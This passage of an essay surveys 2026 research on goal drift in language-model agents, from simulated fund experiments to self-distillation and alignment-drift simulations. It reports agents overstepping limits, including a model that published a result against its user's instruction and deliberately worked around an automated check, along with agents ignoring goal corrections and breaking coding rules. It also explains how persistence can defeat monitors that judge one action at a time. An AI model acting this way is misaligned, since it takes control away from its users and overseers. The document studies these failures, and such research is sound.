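| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | substantial after 16 steps |

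With the short prompt to minimise emissions, drift under pressure was lower, between 0.25 and 0.37. When Arike and colleagues added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore everything else, the drift nearly disappeared. Much of the original drift therefore probably came from how the agent interpreted its instructions. A human manager told to maximise profits would usually assume that a few other things mattered too, and a model that accommodates a worried stakeholder may be inferring what its employer would want. A goal fully specified by a formula leaves no room for such inferences, even when they would be correct.

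The drift after a switch is harder to explain this way, because those prompts always stated the goal explicitly. To test whether the length of the record alone was responsible, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, agents drifted more as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

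Researchers also had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue from records of each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less from its goal when it continued from Sonnet's record than from its own. Sonnet, which had never drifted through action, did so when it continued from GPT-4o mini's record.

A language model chooses its next action by continuing the text so far, so a long record of buying polluting stocks itself makes it more likely to buy more. Under a formal-goal AI's decision rule, past actions matter only as evidence or through their effects on the world. But a planner built to follow that rule might pick up the same habit of imitation if its developers trained it on examples of behaviour. The experiment is therefore more relevant to Leake's second job, building an AI that pursues a given formula, than to the choice of formula.

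At the end of each goal-switching run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following, and the answers mostly matched the behaviour. Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of the runs that combined a switch with hostile emails. So the weaker agents sometimes misstated their goal as well as failing to carry it out, which makes their failure different from that of the AI with the flipped sign.

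### Whether newer models drift less

Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation to compare later models, because Sonnet already did so well in it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reused it but added harder tests. With an explicit prompt and the goal of maximising profits, GPT-4o mini still drifted under pressure. Five newer models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

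The models did much worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini drifted even further. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason in writing before they act generally identified the right goal but often failed to return to it fully. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to it fully. In the hardest version, where GPT-4o mini had completed a 32-step first phase and a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, though it also looks like a plan carried out halfway.

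The effect depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Most models recovered when given GPT-4o mini's record, and only Qwen3 still drifted notably after taking over under pressure. Recovery may have been easier here because the task requires little more than sorting a list.

In another test, after the models had spent 15 steps maximising profits, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions without announcing it. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old goal, either because they hadn't noticed the change or because they gave the earlier record more weight. Carrying on like this need not involve any reasoning about the future, even though it looks from outside like an agent protecting its goal. Designers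 who saw a formal-goal AI ignore a correction would also find it hard to tell whether the cause was habit or strategy.

A model's trained values can also lead it to break an instruction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), coding agents received 12 programming tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the rule. When the rule put efficiency first and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations at the start to breaking the rule every time by the ninth task. It almost never broke the rule when security came first. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry on two of the three pairs of values. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted away from privacy when comments stressed the usefulness of the data.

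Some of these violations are what a careful programmer would do if an employer asked for passwords to be written into the source code. But Saebo and colleagues point out that anyone who can add comments to the code could exploit this, for instance by inventing a security problem. These agents have trained values as well as an instruction, and under pressure the values sometimes override the instruction. If developers trained an AI first and added its formal goal as a formula afterwards, the trained values could override the formula in the same way. An AI that chose every action by the formula would not have this problem, but it would write in the passwords if that scored best under the formula.

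Both 2026 studies tested models released in 2025 or earlier, so their results may not hold for later systems. Among the models tested, the newer ones resist direct pressure much better, but many still drift when the record they are given already contains drift.

### Losing the goal or losing the thread

Two agents can get the same drift score for different reasons. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates "commitment drift", where the goal is missing from the text that the model reads later, from "binding drift", where the goal is still there but the model no longer connects it to the thing it refers to. For example, an agent told to manage orders for a northern warehouse would show commitment drift if it left the instruction out when condensing its notes, and binding drift if it kept the instruction but started applying it to the southern warehouse.

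A formula held permanently in memory should prevent commitment drift as long as the AI keeps consulting it, but it does much less to prevent binding drift. QACI has to be attached to the right data in the right world, and an AI with limited attention might attach it correctly at first and wrongly later, even if the formula stays the same.

Longer memory may not be enough either. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model falls into a loop of confused behaviour in some runs and rarely gets out. These breakdowns have no clear relation to when the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once) fills up. A formal-goal AI would need some way to notice that its reasoning had broken down, which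 a correct goal does not provide.

An agent in such a loop isn't pursuing a different goal. It may not be pursuing any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. For squared errors, the split is

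average error = bias² + variance

Suppose an AI is meant to light ten lamps. If it lights six every time, its bias is −4 and its variance is 0, so its average squared error is 16. If it lights six half the time and fourteen the other half, its bias is 0 and its variance is 16, so its average squared error is also 16. In the first case an observer might suspect that the AI's goal is to light six lamps, but in the second the observer would have no reason to suspect any particular goal.

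Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error due to variance rose with model size in some experiments and fell in others, so they doubt that larger models alone will eliminate the variance. They expect future AIs to cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour more often than through consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. That forecast doesn't apply to a formal-goal AI that works as designed, because better reasoning will remove the variance but not any bias caused by a wrong formula.

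### Drift over many modifications

In the simulated fund experiments, the model stayed the same and only its input text changed. Developers also retrain their models and use old models to help produce new ones. According to the alignment drift hypothesis, a system that starts out aligned will tend to become misaligned over many such modifications, even if developers keep only the versions that appear aligned.

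The argument starts with retraining, which usually changes more than developers intend. There are many more ways to pursue the wrong thing than the right one, so most unintended changes to a system's goals will be for the worse. Developers can reject the changes that tests reveal, but the rest pass into the next version and add up, like undetected errors in a long series of self-modifications. Selection can speed this up, because a trait that improves test results will spread whether or not it is useful elsewhere.

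The conclusion depends on the tests continuing to miss the same kinds of change. If developers improve their tests, they may find a flaw that was missed five versions ago and train it out. The hypothesis is true only if new hidden flaws appear faster than developers find old ones, and whether they do is an empirical question.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, explored the mechanism with a toy simulation. Each model in a population holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test signal, which is how good it looks to an evaluator, and a true value. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good and does harm. If both quantities follow a normal distribution around zero with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

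1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

which is 25% when the test carries no information about true value and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. Models with better test scores then leave more descendants. With ρ at 0, the deceptive share ended at about 35% on average. With a perfect test, it ended at 0.

Adding random changes between generations made the test less reliable. Under the strongest selection, these changes raised the models' average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. Yet as selection got stronger, the models' average true value fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083.

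In Eicher's simulation, regularly changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Making the evaluator more perceptive over time reduced the deceptive share by 4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both methods with random changes reduced the deceptive share by 9 percentage points, raised true value and left test scores roughly unchanged. The simulation shows that the hypothesis is coherent, but it doesn't show how fast real systems would drift, because the simulated beliefs act independently and Eicher chose how many would be deceptive.

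There is some evidence of drift in real models. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly retrained two open models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, on their own answers to a small set of harmful requests, all of which the models answered safely at first. In each round, the model learned to reproduce what it would have written if it had also received a short, harmless remark. In the strongest version, compliance with a separate set of unsafe requests rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4, while performance on tasks such as mathematics held up. The effect was worse in larger models. Retraining on harmless requests also caused it, but only when the requests were specially selected rather than chosen at random.

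This result tests only half of the hypothesis, because nobody rejected the versions that looked unsafe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported results from the stage of training with the highest unsafe scores, which is reasonable when looking for a danger but is the opposite of selecting for apparent alignment. A developer who ran the same safety tests after every round would have noticed the unsafe scores and stopped. It is still unknown whether a similar process could produce changes that such tests miss.

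Comparisons between commercial releases have given mixed results. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers eight releases from four families of models that handle both text and images. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often with the later GPT and Claude releases (by 8% and 10%) and less often with the later Pixtral and Qwen releases (by 7% and 5%). Claude's models still had the lowest expected harm of the four families. Such mixed results over so few releases would be expected if developers sometimes fix problems and sometimes introduce them, and they neither support nor rule out a slow trend.

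*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) found stability in six models that could rewrite their own system prompts. The models started from an empty prompt and could test each draft in conversation and decide when to stop. Across 54 experiments, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six, including in one GPT-4o run of about 100 rewrites. The two Claude models eventually chose to stop in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs.

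The result covers only the content of the prompts and not the models' behavior. The models' trained parameters never changed, so each model wrote every version of its own prompt and could keep putting the same values back. This setup resembles an AI that compares each new version of itself with a protected original. In the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, each retrained model became the teacher for the next round, so there was no fixed reference. This contrast provides some support for giving a self-modifying AI a fixed reference, such as a formal goal.

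### Persisting beyond what anyone authorised

An agent can also fail by pursuing its task too persistently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which the company was trying out internally. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it. In one case, its user told it to share a result only internally, but it published the result outside the company, as the instructions for a public benchmark required. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automated check blocked it, it deliberately worked around the check and said so.

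Persistence matters partly because an agent that keeps trying is more likely to get past a restriction. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an agent that gives up after five attempts gets through about 5% of the time, and one that makes 300 gets through about 95% of the time. A test on short runs would therefore make the restriction look much safer than it is. Each attempt may also look harmless on its own, so a monitor that approves or blocks one action at a time can fail to detect that the agent is working around the restriction.

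OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can interrupt it. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, these safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor and restored limited access. The report is the company's own account, and it shows that the failure happens but doesn't give its frequency.

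Limited memory partly explains why agents exceed their limits. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that a model trained to remember them better stayed within its limits for longer. But forgetting can't explain the case in which the model knew about a check and worked around it. That model seems to have treated the check as an obstacle to its goal of completing the task.

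An AI with a formal goal would routinely get around a restriction that its formula left out. Suppose the formula gives 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. If the AI has a 20% chance of finishing when it respects the restriction and a 70% chance when it doesn't, it will get around the restriction. Its users' wishes affect the calculation only if ignoring them makes success less likely. If the formula also subtracted 0.6 for getting around the restriction, doing so would be worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and respecting it would be worth 0.2, so the AI would comply. As with penalties for deception, the designers would first have to define what they were penalising.

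Better memory helped OpenAI's model because the limits were among the things it had to remember. Better memory would help a formal-goal AI in the same way only if its formula included the limits. Menon and colleagues worry that trained agents that resist drift may also be harder to correct and better able to sustain a deception. An agent that drifts from its goal after a few hundred steps is unreliable, but it also can't pursue a bad goal for long.
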